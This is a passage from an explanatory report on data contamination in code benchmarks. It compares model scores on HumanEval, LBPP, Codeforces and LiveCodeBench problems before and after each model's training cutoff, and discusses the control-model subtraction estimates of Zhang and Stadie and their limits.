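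The differences between models' gaps are more informative than the average gap, because all the models attempted the same problems. Mistral Large had the highest HumanEval score of the 28 models and came fifth on LBPP, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet came third on HumanEval and first on LBPP. Mistral Large's gap was 18 points larger than Claude's, nearly three standard errors. Mistral Large may have relied more on having seen HumanEval, but 28 models make 378 pairs, and some pairs will differ this much by chance. Claude may also be better at hard problems.

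Jain and colleagues found a clearer pattern when they compared HumanEval+ scores with scores on the easy problems in LiveCodeBench. Base models and closed commercial models did about equally well on both, but many fine-tuned open models did much better on HumanEval+. DeepSeek-Instruct-1.3B, for example, solved 59.8% of HumanEval+ and 26.3% of the easy LiveCodeBench problems.

The base models are a rough control. Their scores suggest that the easy contest problems aren't much harder than HumanEval+, so the extra gap probably arose during fine-tuning. Memorised answers aren't the only possible cause, because fine-tuning data often consist of short Python exercises, and a model trained on those will improve more at HumanEval than at contests.

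### Before and after a training cutoff

A model's training data end at its training cutoff, so they can't include problems written after that date. Dated problems can therefore be split into an exposed group and an unexposed group without searching the training data. In March 2023, Horace He reported that GPT-4 had solved all ten easy Codeforces problems from before 2021 that he tried and none of ten recent ones.

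Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) followed up this observation with a large study, *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*. They counted how often public GitHub projects mentioned each of 6,738 Codeforces problems from before GPT-4's September 2021 cutoff and 1,378 from after it. They then tested whether this count predicted the share of tests that GPT-4's program passed, after controlling for the problem's official difficulty rating.

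Before the cutoff, each unit on a logarithmic scale of mentions raised the odds of passing a test by 4.5%. After the cutoff, mentions made no difference (odds ratio 1.000, 95% interval 0.986 to 1.014). If popular problems were just easier than their ratings suggest, popularity should have helped after the cutoff too. The effect before the cutoff is modest. If the scale uses natural logarithms, ten times as many mentions would raise a 20% pass rate to about 22%.

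The evidence from Project Euler, a site of mathematical puzzles, is more striking but covers fewer problems. GPT-4 had to give the numerical answer without writing a program. It solved some of the older puzzles, doing better on those more popular on GitHub, but none of the 72 newer ones.

Jain and colleagues applied the same idea to LiveCodeBench, whose problems start in May 2023. On LeetCode problems, the base version of DeepSeek-33B fell from about 60% in May to about 0% in September, the month its developers released it. With roughly 18 LeetCode problems a month, a monthly score can have a standard error of 12 points, but a 60-point fall is too large to be chance. Harder problems are also an unlikely explanation, because GPT-4-Turbo's scores showed no drastic change from month to month, and its training data ended in April 2023, before any of these problems existed. DeepSeek's scores on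 AtCoder, another contest site, also stayed fairly stable, perhaps because its training data contained few AtCoder solutions.

Smaller drops are harder to interpret. Codestral solved 36.5% of the problems published up to January 2024 and 28.3% of the later ones. The difference could come from exposure to the earlier problems or from harder contests. *ELABORATION* (2025), a benchmark of competitive programming, reports that scores fell by 9.3% on average on uncontaminated problems. The models solved only 3.4% of the hard unseen problems, so a slightly harder mix of new problems could produce much of that drop.

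To deal with this, Zhang and Stadie measured how much each model's score fell between LiveCodeBench problems from the 160 days before its cutoff and those from the 160 days after, then subtracted the average fall for two control models with later cutoffs. For GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the controls were Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. For the four newer models in the table, they were DeepSeek-V3.2 and MiniMax-M1. The controls may have seen all the problems, but this doesn't matter as long as their exposure doesn't change at the tested model's cutoff.

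| Model | Cutoff | Estimated effect in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 9.0 | Excludes zero |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | 9.5 | Excludes zero |
| GPT-5 mini | May 2024 | 0.5 | −5.8 to 7.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025 version) | July 2024 | 5.1 | −1.3 to 11.5 |
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | −11.9 | −18.5 to −5.1 |
| Kimi K2 (September 2025 version) | December 2024 | −0.2 | −7.8 to 7.5 |

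Among results from dated problems, GPT-4o's gap is the best evidence of a memory effect on code. It stayed at 8.9 points when Zhang and Stadie compared problems of equal difficulty, while Claude's fell to 7.9 and its interval then included zero. One of GPT-4o's two controls, DeepSeek-R1, is in some doubt because *Test of Time*, a 2025 paper on dated benchmarks, lists its cutoff as October 2023, the same as GPT-4o's. But the gap is 9.4 points with Gemini as the only control, so the result depends little on DeepSeek-R1.

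The control models improved more than GPT-5 did on the later problems, so the assumption that both would change equally was wrong. GPT-5's negative result therefore can't mean that exposure made it 12 points worse. The intervals for the other three newer models all include both zero and an effect of 5 points, so they don't show that the models were uncontaminated.

A control model can also be too weak. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 had seen none of the problems, and subtracting its scores gives an effect of 14.5 to 16.8 points. But its results rose and fell over time quite differently from GPT-4o's. A weak model already fails most hard problems, so its score probably drops little when contests become harder. The subtraction then wrongly attributes the stronger model's larger drop to memorisation.

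The 9 points apply only to problems from around the cutoff. Zhang and Stadie's estimates of the effect on all the older problems ranged from −10.5 to 17.2 points for GPT-4o, depending on how they extended the trend.

Nobody can run this comparison on HumanEval or MBPP with a current model, because both date from 2021 and every current model's training data extend well beyond that. Other old benchmarks have the same problem. *BenchChecker* (2026), a study of bug-fixing benchmarks whose solutions mostly predate 2023, instead estimates which items a model has seen. Closed models did significantly worse on the items that remained after the suspected leaks were removed. But those items may also be harder because they come from less popular projects.

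Scores that stay level across a model's training cutoff don't prove that a benchmark is uncontaminated. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's o4-mini to rewrite the statements of 400 LiveCodeBench problems so that the same solutions still worked. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had scored lower on original problems published after their cutoffs, but this drop was no longer clear on the rewritten versions. Rewriting the older problems didn't change the models' earlier exposure to them, so the drop had depended on their wording.

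This experiment includes original and rewritten problems from before and after the cutoff, which are the four groups the subtraction needs. If rewriting lowered scores only on the older problems, memorisation would be the natural explanation. But the paper plots the scores without giving the underlying numbers, and the rewriting might have made the newer problems easier to understand. Publishing each model's four averages, with the number of problems lost and gained, would resolve most of this uncertainty.
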